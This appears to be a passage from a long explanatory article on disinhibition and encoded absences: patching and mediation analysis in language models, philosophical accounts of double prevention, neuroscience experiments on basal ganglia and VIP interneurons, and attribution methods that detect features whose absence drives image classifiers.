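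This also explains why noising and denoising can disagree. Patching B's value from the S = 1 run into the S = 0 run measures the indirect effect of turning S on, and the opposite patch measures the indirect effect of turning S off. In the network with the extra connection, the first patch gives +2 and the second gives 0.

Each step in a causal chain can therefore have a strong effect even when the total effect is weak. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, which makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life. Yet the boulder did not cause the hiker's survival, because the hiker would have survived without it. The boulder threatens the hiker by one route and removes the threat by another, much as intelligence both prevents and causes errors. Kramár and colleagues measured cancellation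 between routes in Pythia, a family of language models.

Mueller proposes keeping some units that affect other units inside the network, even if they barely change the final output. He tested this on a feature in Pythia 70M that helps continue sequences of numbers. An earlier analysis had scored units by their effect on the model's prediction, and its diagram showed nothing leading into this feature. When Mueller instead scored units by their effect on the feature's own activation, the new diagram showed features for individual numbers feeding features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The same change would help with disinhibition, because a researcher who suspects that a unit is an inhibitor can look for what lowered its activation. The drawback is a larger diagram, with some features that reflect quirks of the chosen text.

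### Mediation analysis in language models

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used Pearl's direct and indirect effects to study gender bias in the language model GPT-2, with prompts such as "The nurse said that". Their outcome was the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. For this prompt, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They expressed each effect as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and gave the neuron the value it had with "man".

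Across 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions, the average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112. In a copy with random weights it was 0.12, so the bias came from training. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them. The attention-head experiments used longer sentences and swapped "she" for "he". Changing 10 of the model's 144 heads matched the effect of changing every head.

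Many of the other heads and neurons reduced the effect. Ten heads can match the effect of all 144 partly because some of the remaining 134 counteract them, so a small group that reproduces the total effect may omit components that affect the output.

The heads' separate indirect effects summed to within about 11% of their joint effect. The neurons' effects did not add up this way. In GPT-2 small, they summed to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce each other, but some of the gap may come from measuring effects with a ratio. If 100 neurons each raise the ratio by 4%, their separate effects sum to 4, but together they multiply it by 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, even if each one acts independently on the logits.

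They also found that the direct and indirect effects of the leading heads added up to roughly the total, which isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear model. As a check, they compared each head's indirect effect under the original pronoun with its effect under the swapped one. The two were close (fitted slope 1.04, R² 0.78), so heads interacted little with the rest of the sentence in this task. This doesn't rule out strong interactions elsewhere.

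Researchers still use the basic measurement, since activation patching measures an indirect effect. Many later researchers replaced the probability ratio with a difference between logits, which avoids the compounding problem. Others patched individual connections or the features of sparse autoencoders, and assembled the results into circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one task. Most circuit methods still used only noising, and that choice is important because of redundancy.

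### Two inhibitors doing the same job

Add a second inhibitor to the three-unit network, with the same connections as the first:

B₁ = B₂ = ReLU(1 − 2S)

Y = ReLU(2 − 3B₁ − 3B₂)

When S = 0, both inhibitors are on and Y is 0. When S = 1, both are off and Y is 2. The table shows how Y changes when patching sets one or both inhibitors to their values from the other run.

| Patched units | Run with S = 0 | Run with S = 1 |
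|---|---|---|
| B₁ alone | 0 | −2 |
| B₂ alone | 0 | −2 |
| Both | +2 | −2 |

While both inhibitors are on, removing either B₁ or B₂ doesn't change Y, because the other is enough to keep it at zero. When both are off, switching either one on returns Y to zero. With B₁ as the mediator, the natural indirect effect of turning S on is 0, because B₂ is still on. The natural direct effect, which here includes the route through B₂, is also 0, because B₁ is still on. The total effect is 2, so neither the direct nor the indirect effect accounts for any of it.

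Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the usual example, which Mueller repeats, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. In preemption, a related case, one cause keeps another from acting. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle had she missed. With preemption, a researcher who has found the first cause can remove it and see what takes over. With overdetermination, removing any one cause leaves the outcome unchanged, and testing combinations soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone form 10,296 pairs.

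Mueller therefore recommends testing units both by ablating them where they are active and by injecting a high activation where they are not. The right-hand column of the table supports this, since injection finds both inhibitors. However, injecting an arbitrary high value would also flag an inhibitor that neither input switches on. Using the unit's activation from the contrast run avoids this mistake.

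How often full redundancy occurs is uncertain. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although backup components were well documented. He expected the effects of causes to often add together, which leaves each cause detectable. In the example, each inhibitor becomes detectable if the weights are −1.5 instead of −3. Removing one inhibitor then raises Y to 0.5, and removing both raises it to 2. A search would find each inhibitor, but with only a quarter of the joint effect.

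*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such cases as logic gates. An AND gate responds only if all its inputs are present, an OR gate responds if any one of them is, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes its own share. The paper shows that noising recovers every input of AND and ADDER gates, while denoising does so for OR and ADDER gates. A search that leaves earlier patches in place can find one input of a gate it would otherwise miss, but which input it finds depends on the order of the search.

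Their definitions include no NOT gate, so applying them to inhibition takes a further step. Y is on when B₁ and B₂ are both off, so the release of Y is an AND gate over two absences. In the same circuit, Y is off when B₁ or B₂ is on, so the suppression of Y is an OR gate. Someone who asks why Y is high will find both inhibitors by noising, but someone who asks why Y is low needs denoising, because noising will find neither.

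Chen and colleagues run both procedures and compare the results. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small, they checked the labels by removing connections to the same unit. Removing one OR connection changed little, removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, and removing a second ADDER connection clearly added to the damage. Most OR connections into a unit came from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

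On three language tasks, deleting a circuit found with both procedures reduced the model's performance more than deleting an equally large one found by noising alone, so the combined search had missed less. The combined circuits were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour when run by themselves, as expected, because one input of an OR gate is enough to reproduce its output. Testing whether a circuit can do the task is therefore a poor way to detect missing inhibitors. The labels also depend on Chen and colleagues' choice to keep the same number of connections from each procedure. If one list were much longer, some ADDER connections would be mislabelled.

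### Is removing a preventer a cause?

The calculations don't settle whether S counts as a cause of Y. Philosophers debate the same structure under the name double prevention, where one event prevents something that would have prevented the outcome. David Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation. *Double Prevention and Powers* (2009) discusses a billiards example in which one collision stops a ball from hitting a second ball, which rolls on and has a collision of its own. The last collision would not have happened without the first, so Lewis would count the first as one of its causes.

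In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall disagrees in part. In his example, Suzy is flying to bomb a target. Hundreds of miles away, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have received orders to attack her. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no chain of events connects the two. Counting the shot as a cause also leads to odd results if a cause of a cause is itself a cause. The enemy pilot was in the air only because his alarm clock rang, so the alarm would be a cause of the bombing.

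Hall adds that the dependence rests on facts outside the events themselves. If the enemy base had never intended to order an attack, Billy's shot and Suzy's flight could have been the same, but the bombing would not have depended on the shot. The three-unit network has the same property, since lowering B's bias to −1 removes Y's dependence on S without changing any activation in the run with S = 1. A researcher therefore can't detect disinhibition from the activations in that run alone, and also needs the weights and biases or a second run.

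*Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow, 2023) reviews Jonathan Schaffer's argument that double prevention can be causation, which relies on cases that people readily accept as causal. Pulling a trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring, and the spring then drives the striker into the cartridge. If double prevention is never causation, pulling the trigger does not cause the gun to fire. Similarly, calcium makes a muscle contract by stopping a protein from blocking the contraction.

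Under Skow's compromise, removing a preventer counts as causation only if the preventer was already holding the outcome back, as the catch was. Billy's action doesn't count, because he stopped the preventer before it had begun. On this test, releasing a parked car's handbrake causes the car to roll. S would probably fail the test, because when S = 1 the inhibitor B never becomes active and so never holds Y down.

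Hall's own solution, which suits networks better, is to distinguish two kinds of causation, dependence and production, and to count double prevention only as dependence. Direct contribution roughly measures production, since it shows what is adding to the output at that moment, while patching measures dependence. Anyone who wants to change a network's behavior needs to know about dependence, because switching S off will lower Y whether or not S produced Y.

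## Disinhibition in the brain and how it was found

Researchers established that brains use disinhibition by combining recordings, maps of connections, and experiments that silenced or excited one type of cell. They had to combine these methods because they couldn't run a brain twice on the same input and overwrite one activation the second time. Silencing a cell resembles ablation and exciting it resembles patching, and the biological experiments miss some of the same things as the methods for artificial networks.

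Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's firing rate corresponds to a unit's activation. Excitatory neurons mostly release the chemical glutamate, which makes the receiving cell more likely to fire. Inhibitory neurons mostly release GABA, which makes the receiving cell less likely to fire.

### How the basal ganglia release a movement

The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select movements. Signals from the cortex enter through the striatum. The output neurons sit in two regions, one of them the substantia nigra pars reticulata (the nigra, for short), and they inhibit the thalamus, which sends signals back to the frontal cortex. The direct pathway through this system works by disinhibition:

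1. At rest, the output neurons fire steadily and hold the thalamus down.
2. The cortex excites neurons in the striatum.
3. These striatal neurons are inhibitory, and they silence the output neurons.
4. The thalamic neurons are now free to respond to whatever else is exciting them.

This circuit has the same structure as the three-unit network, with the striatum as S, the nigra as B and the thalamus as Y. The nigra's steady firing corresponds to B's bias. *Cognitive-motor interactions of the basal ganglia in development* also concludes that a separate drive is needed, because striatal firing enables a movement rather than directly causing it as an excitatory connection would. A competing route, the indirect pathway, suppresses movement by raising the firing of the output neurons.

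Chevalier and Deniau traced the sequence in anaesthetised rats in the 1980s. When they excited part of the striatum, nigral neurons stopped firing, and the cells they had been inhibiting began to fire. Another kind of experiment tested only the last link, by injecting the nigra with muscimol, a drug that mimics GABA. This greatly raised the firing of thalamic neurons. The injection corresponds to zero-ablating B in the run with S = 0. It shows that the nigra inhibits the thalamus at rest, but not that the striatum ever lifts this inhibition.

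Recordings from awake animals can show whether the release happens in ordinary behaviour. Monkeys' eye movements depend on a midbrain region that the nigra also inhibits, and Hikosaka and Wurtz found that nigral neurons pause when a monkey makes a rapid eye movement. But the pause could have no effect on the movement, because the cortex might excite the motor centres directly and silence the nigra at the same time.

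To rule that out, an experiment has to prevent the pause. The University of Basel's *A switchboard with precision* describes one on reaching and grasping. Individual nigral neurons paused during specific parts of the movement, such as the reach or the grasp, and fired more during others. Activating nigral neurons with light blocked the behaviour. This intervention is close to patching B's resting value into the run where Y is high, and it shows that the movement needs the pause.

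Increases in nigral firing matter too, and a researcher who looked only for pauses would miss half of how the nigra controls movement. In *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons in the nonhuman primate substantia nigra*, Yoshida and Hikosaka (2025) found that nigral neurons in monkeys fire less to allow a movement and more to suppress one. They also gave causal evidence that excitatory input to the nigra produces the suppression.

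### VIP cells in the cortex

Inhibition in the cortex comes mainly from local cells called interneurons. According to *VIP-Expressing GABAergic Neurons* (Apicella and Marchionni, 2022), inhibitory cells make up 20–30% of cortical neurons, and the rest are excitatory pyramidal cells. Researchers name the main types of interneuron after molecules they contain. Parvalbumin (PV) cells inhibit pyramidal cells around the cell body, where they control its output. Somatostatin (SOM or SST) cells inhibit the dendrites, the branches on which a pyramidal cell receives its input. VIP cells, named after vasoactive intestinal peptide, are only 1–2% of cortical neurons and mainly inhibit SOM cells. When VIP cells fire, SOM cells fire less, and pyramidal cells respond more strongly to the input reaching their dendrites.

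Anatomists working on the hippocampus reported in 1996 that VIP cells preferentially contact other inhibitory cells, according to *Inhibitory and disinhibitory VIP IN-mediated circuits in neocortex* (Dellal, Zurita and colleagues, 2025). The functional studies that made the circuit well known date from 2013 onwards.

A map of contacts doesn't show whether a path is in use, and neither does a product of weights. Connection strength is also a poor guide to influence. *Cortical PV and VIP interneurons similarly influence SST neuron output* (2026) reports that PV and VIP cells have similar effects on the firing of SOM cells even though their individual connections have different properties. Influence also depends on the receiving cell's threshold. Dellal and colleagues report that about 59 picoamperes of current is enough to make a VIP cell fire, compared with 147 for a SOM cell and 257 for a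 PV cell.

Pi, Hangya and colleagues (2013), in *Cortical interneurons that specialize in disinhibitory control*, tested the function of VIP cells with optogenetics, which gives one type of cell a light-sensitive protein so that a flash of light excites or silences only those cells. In awake mice, exciting VIP cells briefly suppressed mainly SOM cells and some PV cells. The team then recorded from VIP cells in the auditory cortex while mice performed a sound-discrimination task. Rewards and punishments both activated the VIP cells strongly and uniformly. VIP activity increased the gain of some pyramidal cells, meaning that their responses grew more steeply with their input.

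The stimulation showed what VIP cells can do when an experimenter activates many of them at once, and the recordings showed that natural events also activate them. Neither result showed that the mouse needed the disinhibition for anything.

Two further experiments address the concerns that exciting all VIP cells at once is unnatural, or that the released cells were responding to the light in some other way. In *Opening holes in the blanket of inhibition*, researchers activated VIP cells one at a time in the visual cortex of living mice. Each cell made a small, brief gap in the inhibition that SOM cells spread across the area. *A parameter-free statistical test for neuronal responsiveness* (Montijn and colleagues, 2021) examined timing in 1,707 cells from the visual cortex of five mice, 1,144 of which changed their firing around the time of the light. Inhibition of the local circuit came first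 and disinhibition later, as expected from a chain of two inhibitory steps. The timing does not show which inhibited cell released which activated cell.

The effect also depends on the state of the network. Slices of cortex switch spontaneously between active and quiet periods, and Apicella and Marchionni describe experiments in which exciting VIP cells during this activity did not change the firing of pyramidal cells. SOM cells inhibit pyramidal cells in the active periods, so based on the wiring diagram, exciting VIP cells should have removed some of that inhibition and increased the firing. The effect also varies by brain area. In the visual cortex, running activates VIP cells and quiets SOM cells, and mice see better while they run. In the auditory cortex, movement makes the processing of sounds worse, and exciting VIP cells doesn't improve it.

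### What a foot shock does

Researchers used fear conditioning to test whether an animal needs disinhibition. *Interneuron Types and Their Circuits in the Basolateral Amygdala* (Hájos, 2021) describes the standard design. A mouse hears a tone several times, each time with a mild shock to the feet. The next day it hears the tone alone, and researchers measure how long it freezes, which is how rodents show fear.

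Letzkus, Wolff and colleagues (2011), in *A disinhibitory microcircuit for associative fear learning in the auditory cortex*, traced the effect of a shock through the auditory cortex of mice learning to fear a tone. The shock triggers acetylcholine signalling that excites interneurons in layer 1, the outermost layer. These interneurons inhibit PV cells in layers 2 and 3, which releases the pyramidal cells there from the PV cells' inhibition. Letzkus and colleagues recorded responses to the shock at each stage. When they blocked the disinhibition of the pyramidal cells, with drugs in some experiments and light in others, the mice no longer learned to fear the tone.

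Without the block, the recordings could also have been explained by the shock exciting pyramidal cells through a separate route, with the quieting of PV cells incidental. The block shows that learning fails without the release from inhibition. Alone, it would be weak evidence about the circuit, because almost anything that dampens pyramidal cells at the right moment might disrupt learning. The evidence that layer 1 cells cause the release comes from the recordings.

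The same laboratory then studied the amygdala, a region central to fear memory. In 2014, Wolff and colleagues found that PV cell activity there helped learning when it occurred during the tone but hindered it when it occurred during the shock. During the tone, PV cells fired and inhibited SOM cells, releasing the dendrites of the excitatory cells from inhibition. During the shock, both PV and SOM cells fell quiet. Exciting PV cells throughout the trial would have mixed the two effects and might have revealed neither.

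It was still unclear which cells silenced the PV and SOM cells during the shock. Krabbe, Paradiso and colleagues (2018) suspected VIP cells and tested this idea in three ways in *Adaptive disinhibitory gating by VIP interneurons permits associative learning*.

Krabbe and colleagues began by recording from freely moving mice that carried miniature microscopes on their heads. The microscopes measured calcium signals, which rise when a cell fires. The shock activated 76% of 170 VIP cells, while only 24% responded to a control tone that never came with a shock. By contrast, the shock inhibited 34% of 152 SOM cells. The PV results fit the 2014 account less well, since the shock inhibited only 20% of 46 PV cells and the overall pattern resembled that of VIP cells.

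Next came the wiring. In slices of the amygdala, Krabbe and colleagues excited VIP cells with light and measured the currents in their neighbours:

| Cells recorded | Number | Share inhibited by VIP cells |
|---|---|---|
| SOM interneurons | 46 | 100% |
| PV interneurons | 60 | 92% |
| Excitatory projection neurons | 72 | 49% |

VIP cells also produced weaker currents in projection neurons, which carry the amygdala's output, than PV and SOM cells did. Activating VIP cells reliably stopped SOM and PV cells from firing but had no such effect on projection neurons.

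Finally, Krabbe and colleagues silenced VIP cells with light during the shock. Projection neurons then responded less to the shock, and fewer of them came to respond to the tone. In another group of mice, given a single pairing of tone and shock, silencing VIP cells reduced freezing at the tone a day later. These mice reacted to the shock as usual, so they still felt it. They also learned normally when the researchers paired a different tone with a shock and left the light off, so the treatment had not damaged their ability to learn.

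Each of these experiments alone leaves another explanation open. Given only the imaging, VIP cells and projection neurons might both be responding to the shock without influencing each other. The slice recordings reveal connections, but in tissue that receives no shock, so they don't show whether a shock engages those connections. The silencing experiment shows that VIP activity matters, but not whether VIP cells release projection neurons from inhibition or excite them directly by some unknown route. The slice recordings make direct excitation unlikely. Silencing, like noising, tests whether the activity is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient for learning, a researcher would need to excite the VIP cells without a shock.

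Results depend on when the recording takes place as well as on the method. VIP cells responded less to the shock as training went on. Krabbe and colleagues followed 201 of these cells into a second day of training to check whether they were merely fatigued. After a night's rest, the response to the shock was still low and the response to the tone had grown, so the cells were probably signalling an event that the mouse did not expect. Recordings made only from trained mice would have shown a much smaller response to the shock. The choice of contrast input in artificial networks carries a similar risk of missing a response.

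### One cell type with opposed effects

Nearly half the projection neurons in the amygdala received some inhibition directly from VIP cells. In mediation analysis terms, VIP cells have a negative direct effect on excitatory cells and a positive indirect effect through SOM and PV cells. Stimulating all VIP cells measures the sum of these effects. Krabbe and colleagues found that projection neurons responded less to the shock when VIP cells were silent, so the positive effect was larger there. The balance could differ elsewhere.

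Part of the trouble is that "VIP cell" is too broad a category. Dellal and colleagues divided the VIP cells of the mouse somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, into four populations by checking which other molecules they contain. One population contains calretinin and inhibits almost only SOM cells. Another inhibits mainly SOM cells but also PV cells. The other two contain cholecystokinin and inhibit pyramidal cells directly, and one has hardly any connections to SOM cells. Exciting that population would inhibit pyramidal cells without disinhibiting them.

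Most earlier studies used a single genetic marker to control all VIP cells together, and many recordings group the cells in the same way. *Common Principles in Functional Organization of VIP/Calretinin Cell-Driven Disinhibitory Circuits* (Guet-McCreight, Skinner and Topolnik, 2020) points out that calcium imaging of VIP cells can combine cells that inhibit pyramidal cells with cells that disinhibit them. If the two groups respond strongly but in opposite directions, their average could be near zero. Selecting cells by two markers at once, as Dellal and colleagues did, reduces the problem.

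Natural signals may also excite the populations of VIP cells unequally. When Dellal and colleagues excited axons from the motor cortex, the population that inhibits SOM and PV cells responded most strongly. A flash of light that excites every VIP cell equally therefore doesn't reproduce the motor cortex's input, and could produce a different balance of inhibition and disinhibition.

### When exciting inhibitory cells makes them fire less

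The sign rule assumes that signals travel in one direction. Cortical cells also send signals back to the cells that excited or inhibited them, and this feedback can reverse the expected effect of a stimulus. Consider a group of excitatory cells with firing rate E and a group of inhibitory cells with firing rate I. Suppose each group settles at a rate equal to its total input:

E = 2E − 2I + 5

I = 2E − I + 2

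The term 2E in the first line comes from excitatory cells exciting each other, and the constants are inputs from outside the circuit. The solution is E = 3 and I = 4.

If a light adds 1 to the input of the inhibitory cells, the constant in the second line changes from 2 to 3, and the solution becomes E = 2 and I = 3.5. The inhibitory cells now fire less than before, even though the light excites them.

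The inhibitory cells fire faster at first, which lowers the excitatory cells' rate, E. Because the excitatory cells excite each other, a small fall in their rate leads to a larger one. By the time the rates settle, the inhibitory cells have gained 1 in input from the light and lost 2 from the excitatory cells. They also inhibit each other slightly less, which adds back 0.5, so the net fall is 0.5.

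For general weights, written as positive numbers with the receiving group first, the change in I for each unit of added input is

(1 − w_EE) / [(1 − w_EE)(1 + w_II) + w_EI · w_IE]

The rates are stable only if the denominator is positive, so the sign of the change in I depends on w_EE, the strength with which excitatory cells excite each other. If w_EE is above 1, the change in I is negative, and the excitatory cells' activity would grow uncontrollably without inhibition. Neuroscientists call such a circuit an inhibition-stabilised network. If w_EE were 0 in this example, the same light would raise I by 1/6.

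Tsodyks and colleagues described this paradoxical effect in a model in 1997. In 2020, Sanzeni and colleagues reported it in the visual, somatosensory and motor cortex of mice. The 1997 model has only one kind of inhibitory cell, so it can't predict which of the kinds found in the brain will show the effect.

The effect makes disinhibition harder to recognise. A fall in the firing of inhibitory cells doesn't prove that other cells inhibited them, because they may have lost excitation instead. This is one reason Pi and colleagues and Krabbe and colleagues measured connections in brain slices as well as activity in living mice.

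A circuit can also release its excitatory cells and end with the inhibitory cells firing more. If VIP cells subtract 1 from the inhibitory cells' input in the model, E rises from 3 to 4 and I from 4 to 4.5. The inhibitory cells slow down only briefly, until the released excitatory cells drive them back up. A researcher who compared average rates before and after, looking for inhibitory cells that fired less, would wrongly rule these cells out. Recordings fast enough to catch the initial drop can avoid this mistake.

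Exciting cells does not always have the opposite effect of silencing them. In the auditory cortex of awake mice, silencing SOM cells increased the gain of responses to tones, while silencing PV cells made neighbouring cells less selective for particular tones. Exciting SOM or PV cells revealed no such difference, so someone who ran only the excitation experiments would have concluded that the two types do the same job.

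### How far the comparison with artificial networks goes

To demonstrate disinhibition in a brain or an artificial network, a researcher has to show that the inhibitor was active beforehand, that something silenced it, and that the output depends on that silencing. The demonstration differs between the two mostly in how easy each step is.

Most neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them. A cell that releases GABA generally inhibits its targets, with exceptions such as the VIP cells that also release acetylcholine. A unit in an artificial network can have both positive and negative outgoing weights, so it may excite some parts of the network and inhibit others. In these networks, "inhibitory" therefore describes a connection or an effect on a particular input, and sorting the units into excitatory and inhibitory types would be misleading.

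Nigral neurons fire constantly, which also helps neuroscientists because a silence stands out in a recording. In a language model, most sparse features are zero at any given time, so one more zero is hard to notice. The closest match to a nigral neuron is a feature that is active by default until another feature suppresses it.

Recurrence, on the other hand, makes the brain harder to study. When a transformer processes a token, the computation runs from earlier layers to later ones, so a unit's output can't return to change that unit in the same pass. The paradoxical effect of the inhibition-stabilised network therefore can't occur within a pass, although the text a model generates feeds back into its later computation. Patching is also more exact than optogenetics, because light adds to a cell's input and the circuit can still push the cell's rate up or down. Krabbe and colleagues also needed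 separate control mice, because an animal can learn a particular association for the first time only once.

Krabbe and colleagues could silence VIP cells as a group because the cells share a genetic marker, and they could choose that group because anatomists had already seen which cells it contacts. The inhibitory units of a trained network have no such marker, so researchers have to identify them from their weights or effects.

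## Image classifiers that respond to absent features

A network that sorts photographs by dog breed can use features that are missing from a photograph as well as those that are present. Suppose that features typical of a Sussex spaniel lower the activation of a unit that supports the answer "Irish setter". The unit is then more active when those features are missing, so their absence counts as evidence for a setter. Standard explanation methods highlight parts of the photograph, so they can't highlight missing features.

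### Inhibition in the weights of InceptionV1

Researchers first found this kind of inhibition by reading the weights of trained networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some of its units respond to curves of one orientation. Earlier curve detectors with a similar orientation excite these units through positive weights, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit them. In later layers, separate pathways respond to dog heads facing left and right. These pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and then both excite units that respond to a head facing either way.

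In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) multiplied weights across several layers of the same network. This showed that one unit's inputs together respond to "the absence of color" in the centre of its field. But this technique can hide inhibition. InceptionV1 has units that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture on the left excites the intermediate units that detect one arrangement and inhibits those that detect the other. Both kinds of intermediate unit excite the boundary detector, so the products of the weights cancel, and fine texture appears to have no influence.

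These examples came from studying a few circuits by hand. They didn't show how common such inhibition is, or whether an automatic method could find it.

### Defining an encoded absence

Hesse and colleagues gave the phenomenon a general definition. Take an input x and a concept, such as a dog's snout. A neuron with activation z encodes the absence of the concept in the context of x if

z(x with the concept) < z(x without the concept)

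while the rest of the input stays the same. A concept here is any family of image patterns with a shared effect on the neuron. The pattern doesn't need to have a name.

An older method by Mu and Andreas describes neurons with logical formulas that can include NOT. It applies NOT to a concept when a neuron is active in parts of an image that don't contain the concept. This is a correlation, and it can hold even if adding the concept wouldn't change the neuron's activation.

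They construct such a neuron from a negative weight and a source of positive drive. If the drive comes from a second concept, the neuron responds to "this and not that", for example a setter's coat without a spaniel's snout.

In the three-unit network, B encodes the absence of S. Encoding an absence therefore requires only one inhibitory link, while disinhibition requires two. When a photograph contains no spaniel, the spaniel detector is inactive because it has no input, not because another unit has inhibited it. Explanation methods face the same difficulty in both cases, because the detector that matters has an activation of zero.

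### Two small networks with known answers

Hesse and colleagues built a motion detector by hand, copying a classic model of fly vision. Some fruit fly neurons respond to rightward motion, and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so the inhibition helps the fly distinguish it from something moving to the right.

The artificial version receives two consecutive video frames. Its first layer measures left-to-right motion, L, and right-to-left motion, R, each followed by a ReLU. The second layer has two outputs:

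output 1 = L − R

output 2 = 0.5L + 0.5R

If we ignore a final averaging over the image, a sequence with L = 1 and R = 0 sets output 1 to 1 and output 2 to 0.5. A sequence with motion in both directions (L = R = 1) sets them to 0 and 1. Output 1 therefore encodes the absence of right-to-left motion.

For output 1, Integrated Gradients and a search for the image patch that activates the output most strongly both found only left-to-right motion. Both results are correct, but neither reveals the subtraction. Integrated Gradients started from a black image, and R stays at 0 along the path from black to the left-to-right sequence, so the negative weight has no effect. Maximising the output excludes right-to-left motion because it would lower the output.

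The other network learned from data to decide whether a small image contained a green pixel. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels that were mixtures of red and blue, and the number of these pixels followed the same distribution in both classes. The trained network had one hidden channel for green and one for red and blue. (A channel is a group of units that apply the same weights at every position in an image.) The "no green pixel" output had a positive weight from the red-and-blue channel and a negative weight from the green channel, as in the construction.

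Integrated Gradients attributed this output to the red and blue pixels, which drive it but carry no information about the right answer. The green pixel, which determines the right answer, received no credit. Direct contribution failed in a similar way in the three-unit network, where it gave all the credit to the bias.

Hesse and colleagues also tried a counterfactual method, which looks for a patch that changes the prediction when swapped between two images. It correctly picked out the green pixel, but the swap can't show whether the network uses the pixel's presence as evidence for one class, its absence as evidence for the other, or both.

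In the trained network, red and blue pixels also inhibited the "green pixel" output, even though they don't help to distinguish the classes. A network can therefore encode absences that aren't useful for its task.

### Two ways to find the missing concept

Attribution methods normally explain the score for a class using an image of that class. Hesse and colleagues propose also explaining that score on images of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. To find features that lower the "Irish setter" score, a researcher computes attributions for that score on photographs of spaniels and other things. Those features should receive negative attributions.

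In the motion detector, the researcher would explain output 1 using the sequence with motion in both directions. That sequence gives an output of 0, which Integrated Gradients divides into +1 for the left-to-right motion and −1 for the right-to-left motion. The method works because the inhibitor is active in this sequence, as it had to be in a useful reference for the three-unit network. It works only if the researcher keeps the signs of the scores.

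Explaining every class requires more attribution maps. This roughly doubles the computation for two classes, but it would be impractical for every image in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Attributions are also noisy, so a negative score doesn't prove that adding the feature would lower the output.

Their other remedy is to search for inputs that minimise a neuron's activation. The search has to use the sum before the ReLU, because after the ReLU every suppressed input gives 0. For output 1 of the motion detector, the least activating patch shows right-to-left motion. For output 2, the lowest value in the data is 0, so the search correctly finds no input in the data that inhibits it.

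*How neural networks build up their understanding of images* had already noted that optimisation can minimise a neuron's activation to produce "a very negative example", as well as maximise it to produce a very positive one. Hesse and colleagues' contribution was to treat the negative example as evidence of what a neuron encodes. Neuroscientists now study both extremes too. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes using a computer model of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys to search 1.2 million ImageNet images for those that most excite and most suppress each neuron. Many of these neurons fire steadily at rest, so suppression appears as a fall below the resting rate.

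Minimisation takes less computation than non-target attribution because it doesn't require a map for every class and image. But it returns extreme examples, and a neuron may have several inhibitors. Hesse and colleagues looked at two channels in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and found several different concepts among the eight patches that activated each channel least.

Combining the remedies reduces the computation required. For each channel in a late layer of ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues found the ten least activating patches and computed non-target attributions only on the photographs containing those patches. The average negative attribution was 178.25, compared with 112.44 for ten random photographs. The average for random photographs is high partly because Integrated Gradients is noisy and partly because those photographs can also contain inhibiting features. Researchers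 therefore need a random control to interpret these scores.

### Images that excite and inhibit a unit at once

An earlier approach, from 2024, started from the same asymmetry in ReLU. If a unit receives +6 from some features of an image and −5 from others, its sum is 1, so a search for high activations would rank this image below one that provides +3 and no inhibition. An image that provided only the −5 would leave the unit at 0, as a blank image would. The images that activate a unit most therefore tend to lack the features that inhibit it.

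The proposed solution was to study "maximally tense" images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. One visualisation technique splits such an image into a part that excites the unit and a part that inhibits it. Another arranges many images into an atlas of the different ways to excite or inhibit the unit. The motivating example was a banana detector that must not respond to a duck's bill, which looks similar.

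Minimising a unit's activation can find a feature that strongly inhibits the unit but never appears with the features that usually excite it. Such inhibition rarely changes the unit's output. A tense image contains both kinds of feature, so it shows a case where inhibition does affect the output.

Superposition makes tense images harder to interpret. If a network stores features in overlapping sets of neurons, one feature can interfere with another by adding unwanted positive and negative terms to its sum. The attributions then look like those of a tense image, even though the inhibition may serve no function. Hesse and colleagues argue that their definition extends to features stored as directions across many neurons, but a negative effect on such a direction could still be interference.

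### Pasting patches into photographs

Hesse and colleagues tested for encoded absences in large classifiers. For each channel in the last layer before the classification stage, they found the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch was one of the channel's least activating patches, one of its most activating patches, or a patch from a random image. The random patches served as a control, because any pasted patch covers part of the photograph and creates unnatural edges.

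They tested two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives the average activation.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the average by 0.30 and the least activating patch lowered it by 2.04, so damage to the photograph explains only a small part of the drop. Patches chosen with Mu and Andreas's method did no better than random ones. On the channels where that method found a NOT, the average in VGG19 was 2.51 with its patches and 2.53 with random ones.

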